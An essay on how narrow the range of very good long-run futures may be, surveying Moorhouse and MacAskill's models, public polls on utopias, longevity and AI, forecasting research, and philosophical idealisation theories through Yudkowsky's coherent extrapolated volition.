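Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A world of happy, free clones might then be far from ideal because it lacks diversity. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. If the 0.03 were a perfect 1, the product would be about 0.71.

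Their toy model has $N$ independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the average future has value $(1/2)^N$. With five factors that is 1/32, or about 0.03. The chance that a future's value is at most $v$ is

$$P(V \le v) = v\left(1 + L + \frac{L^2}{2} + \frac{L^3}{6} + \frac{L^4}{24}\right), \quad L = -\ln v.$$

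A future better than about three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than about 99.9% of them is worth 0.48, about fourteen times as much. The median is about 0.009, which is below the average because a few very good futures pull the average up.

In this example, Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future. Their official definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which would make the best feasible future worth about 0.64, so a mostly-great future would need to be worth at least 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures in the model reach that value. The share of mostly-great futures would be about 16% with two factors and half with one.

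These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The factors may not be independent, because societies that are good at finding and correcting their mistakes might do well on all of them. They also may not multiply, because more of one good thing can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. The table compares three versions of the five-factor model, each of which defines the best feasible future as its own 99.99th percentile.

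| How the five factors combine | Average value | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied together | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| All equal to one another, multiplied together | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 62% |

The factors have the same average score in every row. The average product also depends on the range of possible scores. If no factor could score below one-half, the average product would be about 0.24 instead of 0.03.

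Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with the example of a person whose life goes well except that she has severe depression or chronic pain. Her wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. That seems right for depression, but somebody with little money and excellent friends can do very well, so doing badly on one factor doesn't always lower wellbeing that much. It is an open question whether too little diversity or too small a population would greatly lower the value of a civilisation. The model shows how a world could do well on nearly everything and still lose most of its value, but doesn't establish that this would happen to ours.

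It also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, since a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) guesses that suffering and other bad things deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things. Including negative futures would lower the average value, perhaps below zero, and would make it riskier to expand humanity's power. But it would not make mostly-great futures more common, so leaving them out does not affect the claim that the range of such futures is narrow.

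### Fussy and easygoing views

A second line of argument concerns which moral views would make the range of mostly-great futures wide, and it doesn't depend on the list of factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, below 1%) when nobody makes a special effort to reach them. The more likely such futures are on a view, the more "easygoing" the view is.

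Total utilitarianism is a clear case of a fussy view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it unbounded and linear because it sets no upper limit on value, and the value of the best achievable outcome grows in proportion to the resources available. They estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use.

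Using every galaxy would not be enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. Suppose a civilisation devotes 10% of its resources to the best possible use and the rest to uses that are 1% as good. It achieves $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or about 11% of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap between the best uses and typical ones is probably large. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

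Neither is strong evidence about what a future civilisation could do with a galaxy. Their better argument is that uncertainty about the gap between the best use and a typical one has much the same effect as a large gap. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as a typical one, and that otherwise it is twice as good. The expected ratio is then about 102.

The natural way to avoid this conclusion is to put an upper limit on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views are fussy too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may already contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is in effect linear again over the range humanity can affect.

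The limit would have to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for a single solar system to get close to it. If the unit of good is one common-sense utopia around one star, and $x$ units have the value $f(x) = 1 - 2^{-x}$, then one utopia is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and ten are worth about 0.999, so a mostly-great future looks easy to reach.

If value has an upper limit, a mostly-great future no longer looks easy to reach once bad things are counted. One option is to apply the limit to goods and bads separately and subtract, so that $g$ units of good and $b$ units of bad have the value $f(g) - f(b)$. A civilisation across $10^{22}$ stars that is splendid everywhere except at one star, which has a full unit of bad, would then have a value of about $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Two such stars would lower the value to 0.25. This view is fussy because it requires a mostly-great future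 to contain almost nothing bad.

The alternative is to subtract the bads first and then apply the limit, which gives $f(g-b)$. Four stars in every ten could be bad and the value would still be almost 1, so this view really is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, the total is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia would then make the future mostly-great, and adding four would make it near-best, at 0.94. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much, and most people would probably agree.

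They raise two further objections to this surviving view. First, because it measures only the difference humanity makes, it can rank one action above another even when the lower-ranked action gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. Second, it handles very bad futures poorly. If value has no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and extinction starts to look attractive. If value has a lower limit, adding vast suffering to an already terrible world makes it hardly any worse.

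### The gamble on extinction

Fussy views also have disturbing implications. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but they think those intuitions are mistaken. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi say that, by their common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction if the alternative were common-sense utopia.

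On a linear view, the numbers are even more extreme. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future is worth at least $0.00001 \times 0.9$, or 0.000009. An ideal society filling the whole Milky Way is worth 0.00000000005, so the gamble is about 180,000 times as good. Common-sense utopia occupies only one solar system, so the gamble beats it by even more, which is the sort of conclusion philosophers call fanatical.

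Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a view about which outcomes are better doesn't settle what anyone should do. Someone can think the gamble more valuable and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse likewise allows that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right plan. This reply removes the worst practical consequence, but most people think the wonderful world is a better prospect than a 0.001% chance of a better one, as well as thinking the exchange forbidden. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that there is something intuitively wrong with ranking the gamble so far above the wonderful world.

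They also suggest why common-sense utopia might seem closer to the best than it is. People tend to think that one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. If the same happened with whole societies, each improvement would reveal room for further improvement. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gap is, because a person whose expectations keep rising may be discovering better possibilities or may just be hard to satisfy.

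### Whether the easygoing liberal could be right

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoingness is unlikely because they find something implausible in each easygoing view. But linear views also have implausible implications, as the gamble shows, and Forethought points out that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. A counterintuitive result therefore can't by itself rule a view out. Someone more confident about common-sense utopia than about the technical objections to bounded views could reasonably remain an easygoing liberal. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says he thinks related views, on which great futures are recognisably human ones, may be less tenable than they first appear, though not "totally doomed".

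Someone who can't choose between the views might average them. Suppose she gives equal weight to one unbounded view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and to each of two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia would barely count as mostly-great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, the best feasible future was therefore correspondingly better than it had seemed. If its value stays fixed at 1, the value of everything of a familiar size falls to less than a billionth of what it was. Someone averaging in this way would have had to start almost ignoring the unbounded view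 on learning that the universe was so big, which seems absurd. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, the unbounded view has more influence because more is at stake on it, and this makes the combined verdict fussy. They call these comparisons "very thorny" and do not press the point.

*Optimization and its Discontents*, from the Cosmos Institute, makes a more sweeping criticism of a newer proposal of MacAskill's called saturationism. Under saturationism, each additional life similar to existing ones adds less value, up to a ceiling, so endless copies of one excellent life are no longer the best future. The institute argues that this fixes the wrong problem. In its view, people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so no theorist can calculate in advance which future is best.

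MacAskill could accept much of this, since he thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and he would rather aim for viatopia than for any particular end state. The range of very good futures could be narrow even if nobody knows which futures fall within it. But the criticism does count against confident estimates of how narrow it is. If people's later discoveries partly determine what is valuable, nobody can now measure how far common-sense utopia falls short of the best future, and fussy and easygoing views are equally guesses about those discoveries.

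### Small fractions of an enormous best

Calling a wonderful world 0.01% as good as the best possible one can make it sound nearly worthless. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that this way of talking has a "missing mood". Someone might imagine a barren future, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

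The misunderstanding comes from changing the standard of comparison. The score measures a future against the best future, so a future can be many times as good as the present and still score close to 0. If astronomers doubled their estimate of the size of the reachable universe, the score of a common-sense utopia would halve on a linear view, though nobody living in it would be worse off.

A reader in the same thread asks why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss. He suggests thinking of society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, and improving the ship. Moorhouse hopes that aiming for great futures and making steady improvements will mostly recommend the same actions, such as preventing a small group from seizing power. The reader replies, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the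 ideal. People then have to choose between a much better world they can probably reach and a near-best one they probably can't.

### What narrowness implies for present wishes

Even if few possible futures are very good, reaching one need not be unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Future people might likewise aim at what is best, by coming to agree about it or by trading with those who disagree.

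A future can fall outside the narrow range of very good futures without containing anything people today would object to, and a future within that range need not contain anything they would hate. On a linear view, humanity could turn the entire Milky Way into common-sense utopias, put the other galaxies to the best possible use, and lose at most about one 20-billionth of the achievable value. Everyone in the Milky Way would have what most people now say they hope for. Whether they would object to what happened in the other galaxies depends on what the best use is. If it is more planets full of flourishing people, few would object. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention brief, simple bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube, and many people would find a universe full of those repellent. The argument that the range is narrow is the same whichever use is best.

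So if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, giving people what they now want is not enough to reach a near-best future, but it doesn't follow that such a future must go against what they want. The argument gives no reason to expect a conflict for futures that are merely much better than today.

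## What people say when asked about possible futures

Pollsters have asked people little about what kind of future they want, and most polls concern the next election or budget. Karnofsky looked for an academic field that studied which long-run futures appeal to which people, and found mainly literary criticism. So he took descriptions of utopias from books, wrote some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them through an online survey service.

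### Descriptions of ideal societies

No description reached an average of 4 on the five-point scale. In the highest-rated one, which Karnofsky quotes in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, people may do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything and choose their own activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want, and everyone is happy and has strong friendships. A shorter version, without the promise of happiness and wealth, still came third. A utopia centred on government did very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because most of his respondents were on the political left.

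The high score for freedom is hard to interpret because the description includes little about how anyone lives. Respondents could fill in the details themselves. A devout farmer and a nightclub owner might both give it a 5 while each pictures a society the other would hate.

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. His main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and study. He says most sentences in a summary of the novel sound like improvements on life today when read individually, but when he pictures the whole community, he imagines fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

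Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and they form friendships by facing them together. One student in Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* wanted scientists and philosophers to keep disagreeing even in an ideal world, because debate makes life more worth living. Utopias sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life in any detail, and each suits only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they couldn't easily list, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

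Simple arithmetic supports the point about homogeneity. Suppose a description has ten features, and each puts off only one reader in ten. If readers' dislikes are independent, only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, will like all ten. People could therefore agree on most of what would make the world better and still dislike every full description of it, which may partly explain why single properties scored so much better than full descriptions.

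Karnofsky places two utopias between his extremes of today's world without cancer and a world of constant pleasure. In the more conservative one, everyone has health, safety and a comfortable income, and people spend their time making or enjoying art, games and science far more ambitious than today's. They still compete, envy each other and fail. In the more radical one, practices like meditation have made nearly everyone calmer and kinder. Karnofsky thinks this second world contains less suffering but sounds a little more dull and alien, and that some such trade-off is unavoidable. He prefers a fifth option to all four, in which people start in a waiting room with a door to each world and choose both a world and a rule for when they may reconsider.

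### Longer lives, enhancement and digital minds

Some surveys cover single large changes instead of whole societies. Starting in 2025, a blogger in the San Francisco Bay Area paid an online polling company to ask panels of a few hundred Americans unusual questions. The remaining respondents in each row were unsure.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health and youth | 66% | 14% |
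| Higher intelligence for everyone | 42% | 19% |
| Settling space | 37% | 16% |
| Being preserved at death for later revival | 27% | 46% |
| Cheap, safe change of physical appearance | 23% | 37% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |

People asked about living forever were choosing for themselves and could change their minds later. In 2013, Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would want treatments that let the average person live to at least 120, without promising them good health. 38% said yes and 56% said no. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which covers 1,785 philosophers, about 45% leaned towards choosing immortality and 41% against.

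Support for enhancement depends on the method. In a 2021 Pew survey of about 10,000 Americans, 13% thought widespread use of brain implants to improve thinking would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. That is far less support than the blogger found for higher intelligence in general. About six in ten of Pew's respondents said the implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

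In a nationally representative American survey in 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for it. A person can hold both views without contradiction, just as someone can oppose breeding a new kind of animal and want the law to protect any that exist.

Uploading, which means replacing a person's brain with a digital copy, raises a further difficulty. In the PhilPeople survey, about 54% of philosophers leaned towards the view that the person would die, and 27% that she would survive. Someone in the first group who rejects a future of uploaded people is rejecting what she takes to be mass death. She might want the same things as someone who favours uploading, and disagree only about whether anyone would be alive to enjoy them.

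### Advanced AI

The largest body of recent data concerns AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. About eight in ten American adults in the poll wanted their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. According to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast".

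Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, from a survey seven months earlier. But Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Only 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but most people who say "too fast" probably do hold that view, while many who say "about right" would probably choose "not sure" if it were offered.

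The policy people seem to favour depends more on the options they are given:

- In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.
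- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed it to compete, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

Someone could honestly give the cautious answer in all three polls. She would want developers to be careful and to pause for now, but not to give up for good.

Americans have also grown more uneasy about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025), 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

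Nearly all these questions are about the pace of change, who controls it, or its effects over the next few years. The polls are good evidence that Americans want a slower and more closely supervised transition, but much weaker evidence about which eventual future they would want. Someone who wants change to slow down may still want the same outcome. The blogger's question about superintelligent AI comes closer to measuring which future people want, but a respondent who expected disaster would say no, however much she might like the result if all went well.

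### Wording, disbelief and appearances

The blogger expected nearly everyone to want a world where people could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well while robots did the rest. Only 51% thought it would make the world better, and 25% thought it would make it worse. He suspected that the robots had reminded people of lost jobs, so he asked about a second version in which goods were created by magic and taken from nobody. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. In a third version, everyone earned ten times as much, and 39% were in favour and 19% opposed.

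With panels of 300 people, chance could move a result by up to about 6 percentage points either way, so it probably doesn't explain the drop from 51% to 38%. The scenarios also differed, since a person with ten times her present income may still have to work. But if small changes in a description can move support this much, the 51% figure reflects the wording of the scenario as well as people's views on abundance.

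Some respondents may not believe the scenario. Someone who reads that the government provides for everyone and that everyone is happy may doubt that any government could manage it, and give a low score to the society she thinks would really result. Her answer is sensible, but it combines a preference with a forecast. Pollsters can try to remove the forecast by telling people to assume that a problem has been solved. The blogger told some respondents to assume that living forever would cause neither overpopulation nor inequality, the two worries people had mentioned most, and the results barely changed. Those worries may not have been people's real reasons, or respondents may not have believed him.

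People may also exaggerate how much they want an ideal world. Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes a post from Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which argues that people who praise peace, justice and fraternity are mostly trying to look good, and that they really crave winning against others. If so, the high score that respondents gave to a world without violent conflict overstates how much people want one. However, respondents to an anonymous online survey have little reason to impress anyone, and Hanson's claim is hard to test. Vanity would raise the scores for utopias while disbelief would lower them, and the size of both effects is unknown.

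### Predicting one's own feelings and preferences

People who understand a scenario, believe it and answer honestly may still be wrong about how they would feel living in it. The psychologists Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students whose university assigned them to residences by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in the popular residences than in the unpopular ones, but a year later there was little difference in happiness between the two groups. When predicting, the students had focused on what varied between the buildings, such as location, and given too little thought to what would be much the same anywhere, such as friends.

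Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this apparent error comes from the questions. People asked how they will feel if an event happens tend to say how they will feel about the event. Researchers later ask them how they feel in general and treat the difference as a mistake. When Levine's team made the questions match, much of the error disappeared. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. A poll about a strange future has the same weakness, because the description leads people to focus on what would be different.

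Tastes and values may change as well as feelings. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. They asked some people how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. For example, 40-year-olds remembered more change than 30-year-olds predicted. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago today.

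People might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this, for personality only, against a separate study that had tested a group of American adults twice, about ten years apart. The actual changes were close to what people remembered and larger than what people predicted.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection. Suppose everyone's score for, say, sociability will rise or fall by one point over the next decade, with equal chances. A person's best single prediction is her present score, so a rational person will predict no change and, looking back, correctly report that she changed by one point. The comparison would show an "illusion" although nobody had made a mistake. The same applies to favourite foods and music, since someone with a 30% chance of losing her taste for jazz should still predict that she will like it. The concert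 prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who knows that her tastes may change should offer less for the future ticket, but that study was small.

The gap between remembered and expected change also seems to vary by culture. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found that it was larger among Americans than among Japanese people. Americans also viewed their past selves more negatively, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how people remember the past.

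So people probably underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the original figures suggest. None of these studies shows which way people's preferences will move. A respondent may be wrong to think she will always feel the same way about brain implants, whether she now hates the idea or likes it.

### The reversal test

If polls can't show which objections would last, one alternative is to examine the objections themselves. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to do this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They wanted to tell status quo bias apart from a considered objection, and their main example was raising human intelligence. The test goes as follows:

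1. Someone says that raising average intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If she says that this would also make things worse, she is committed to thinking that the present level is the best one, or at least better than any level near it.
4. Ask her why. Many levels are possible, and it would be a coincidence if the one we happen to have were the best.

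She might answer that evolution has already found the best level, though Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, in conditions very different from ours. She might also point to the burdens of making the change or the risk of unknown side effects. If she has a good answer, her objection stands; otherwise, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

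The double reversal test is meant for people who do offer such answers. Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale, and a chemical that nobody can remove from the water supply will lower it to 90. A safe gene therapy would permanently add 10 points and so keep the average at 100. Most people would want the therapy. Suppose they get it, and years later the chemical starts to disappear by itself. As people recover, the average will rise to 110. Almost nobody would want to put the chemical back or find some other way to hold the average at 100. They therefore accept a move from 100 to 110, which is the same move the therapy would have produced if the water had never been polluted. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong, though not decisive, reason to favour the therapy in that case too.

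The argument works well against someone who thinks that a society of cleverer people would be worse, or not worth the adjustment, because both cases end in the same society after the same adjustment. It works less well against someone who fears side effects, since by the end of the story people have used the therapy safely for years. A person might also refuse to put the chemical back because it is wrong to poison people, whatever she thinks of the result. Bostrom and Ord ask only about consequences, but it isn't clear that people can judge the consequences separately from the act.

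The test can be applied roughly to longer lives using the 2013 Pew survey. The median respondent's ideal lifespan was 90, when American life expectancy was just under 79. A typical respondent therefore did not think the present length was best, so the simple test does not show that it influenced her choice. But of all possible lengths, she preferred one only about a decade longer than the present one, which suggests that it did. Fear of frailty could also explain her choice. Many people may think of living to 120 as 30 more years of being 90, and the much higher support for living forever in perfect health fits that explanation.

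Both tests need a quantity that can go up or down, and many of the stranger possibilities don't have one. Uploading, for example, has no obvious opposite. When there is such a quantity, like the amount of struggle in life, an objector can often pass by saying that people today have too much of it, that a world with none would be dull, and that the best amount lies in between.

### Existing things worth keeping

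The tests also rest on the assumption that it is a mistake to prefer something because it already exists. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, denied this in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a museum could destroy a good painting and get a slightly finer one in exchange. Someone who cared only about the museum's total beauty would agree to the swap. Cohen thought she would be missing something, because valuing the painting means valuing that particular painting, not just the beauty it adds to the total.

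Cohen distinguished this from personal valuing, which is treasuring a thing for its connection with oneself, as a grandmother might treasure an old pencil sharpener. Both give a person a reason to resist replacing the thing, but neither requires keeping everything as it is. Cohen's conservative wants to keep existing things that have value, so she has no reason to keep cancer or injustice, and she will give up a valuable thing if the gain is large enough. Jacob Nebel argued in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that on a view like this, some status quo bias is entirely rational.

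Cohen's argument applies to some futures much more than to others. Average intelligence and average lifespan are quantities, and nobody cherishes an average lifespan of 79 years the way they might cherish a painting or a village, so his view gives little direct support to someone who opposes longer lives. It gives far more support to someone who objects to replacing humanity with happier beings, or the world's languages with one that is easier to learn. That person can admit that the replacements would be better and still oppose them without confusion. Cohen's argument would not justify opposing happier beings who lived alongside humanity.

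Cohen leaves open how much better a replacement must be before people should accept it. If existing things deserve only a little extra weight, his conservative would reject slightly better worlds but accept a future many times as good. If they deserve a lot, she might reject that future too. His argument also weakens for more distant futures, because nearly all the particular people and things that anyone now cherishes will be gone in a few centuries whatever happens. Some could last much longer, such as the Earth's species, its oldest cities and humanity itself, but these are a small part of what people have in mind when they say a future sounds alien.

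## Deriving a different future from what people want now

Some people who reject a description of the future have misunderstood it, while others would lose something they have good reason to keep. To tell the two apart, philosophers have asked what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. If opponents of a future would favour it under those conditions, it could be based on their preferences even though they reject it now. Whether this argument holds depends on how much a person could change in these ways before her wishes no longer counted as those of the person she is now.

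### One person with full information

People can want things that would not benefit them and fail to want things that would. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though he would love it. People asked about distant futures can make both mistakes, since they may long for a world that would disappoint them and can't long for good things they have never come across.

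Full-information theories are meant to correct both. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the moments when they matter, without being told what to value. In his view, a desire that disappears under this treatment was irrational, and what is good for the person depends on the desires she would have afterwards.

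But an informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the pseudonymous blogger crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She ought to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and wouldn't want to. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she saw her situation fully and vividly and reasoned without error. The adviser knows that the actual person doesn't know the times, and so wants her to look them up.

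On Railton's theory, someone who opposes a future can be mistaken by her own standards if an adviser who saw that future accurately would want her to welcome it.

### Comparing lives that one person cannot combine

The adviser has to compare very different lives. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers the choice between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. She asks how we can compare the loves, hates, pleasures and pains we would have as the different people we would become. Each life shapes the values of the person who lives it, so neither seems to offer a neutral standpoint for comparing the two.

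Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author summarize it, his argument starts from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Somebody who has run a nightclub for twenty years can't find out what a convent is like for a nun who has known nothing else. So the adviser would have to live each life, forget it before living the next, and get all the memories back at the end.

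Sobel doubts that this would work. Suddenly remembering a life of simple faith, among thousands of other lives, is very different from living it, and so many memories at once might drive the adviser mad. If she stayed sane, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Her outlook would also depend on when the process began, so the adviser for a woman of 20 may disagree with the adviser for the same woman at 60.

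Much of this assumes that the adviser must judge every life without error. Defenders of full-information theories reply that people make rough comparisons all the time, and that an adviser who got most comparisons about right would still be worth having. crazy88 and the co-author think the objections have less force against a method for finding out what someone values than against a definition of what is good for her, since a method can be useful without being perfect. They suggest a parliament of several versions of the person, developed from different times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life or lose her memory. They think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except possibly the last, about being better off dead. But someone would still have to choose the members and the voting rules.

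Critics also doubt the verdict's authority. Suppose the adviser says clearly that a woman should welcome some strange future. The woman can't check this, and if all that information has changed the adviser's character as well as the adviser's beliefs, she may wonder why the verdict should count for more than a stranger's opinion.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise preferences at all. We want a watch to work properly because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in changing the battery. Realists can say that informed people are better at detecting what is good, but subjectivists think preferences make things good, so they need another reason to favour the idealised ones. They have one in the marriage case, because the woman wanted a happy marriage and was wrong about how to get it. It is harder to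 see what the reason would be when new information changes what she wants for its own sake.

### Carlsmith's adviser the size of a galaxy

Full information might require a mind very unlike a human one. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain as big as a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that compute something humans have no concept for, which the being describes as a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that produced the being, but for now he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien.

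The same problem comes up on a human scale. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterward. If there is no independent truth about values, it isn't clear what could make one description correct and the other wrong.

So a subjectivist needs some way to say which process of reflection counts, and Carlsmith finds problems with each candidate. Knowing all the facts doesn't settle conflicts between a person's values. Her present opinions about how to reflect may conflict too, and if they were final, she could never find out that they were mistaken. Asking which process her ideal self would approve is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, since a process that brainwashed her into loving paperclips could also make her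 grateful for it. Longer reflection doesn't remove the difficulty, because one can always ask why ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years should settle what she values, rather than a hundred copies thinking for a million years.

Carlsmith still finds some use in reflection. He thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about much else. He treats them as advisers he can listen to or ignore, and thinks he partly creates his values by choosing among them. If he is right, idealisation can give people good reason to avoid some futures, but it probably can't show that one particular strange future is what they really want.

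### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. He asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its makers could reliably give it a goal. In his first example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred chose box A but that his *volition* was for box B.

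Yudkowsky could help Fred by telling him where the diamond is, letting him look inside the boxes, handing him box B, or secretly moving the diamond to box A. All of these get Fred his diamond if he acts sensibly, but only the first two let him make an informed choice. That difference matters for a plan about everyone's future, because people may care about making the choice as well as about what they get.

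Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to be. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He might give quite different answers depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave them. Yet some of the wishes Fred has today already apply. He has never seen a paperclip, but he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

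### The definition, clause by clause

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would wish for under a list of conditions. He admits that the definition is poetic, and explains each clause:

- **Knew more.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **Thought faster.** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would prefer a simpler way. The clause also covers thinking more intelligently.
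- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include the murder.
- **Had grown up farther together.** People develop by living with others, so the procedure should not predict what each of them would become alone in a padded cell.
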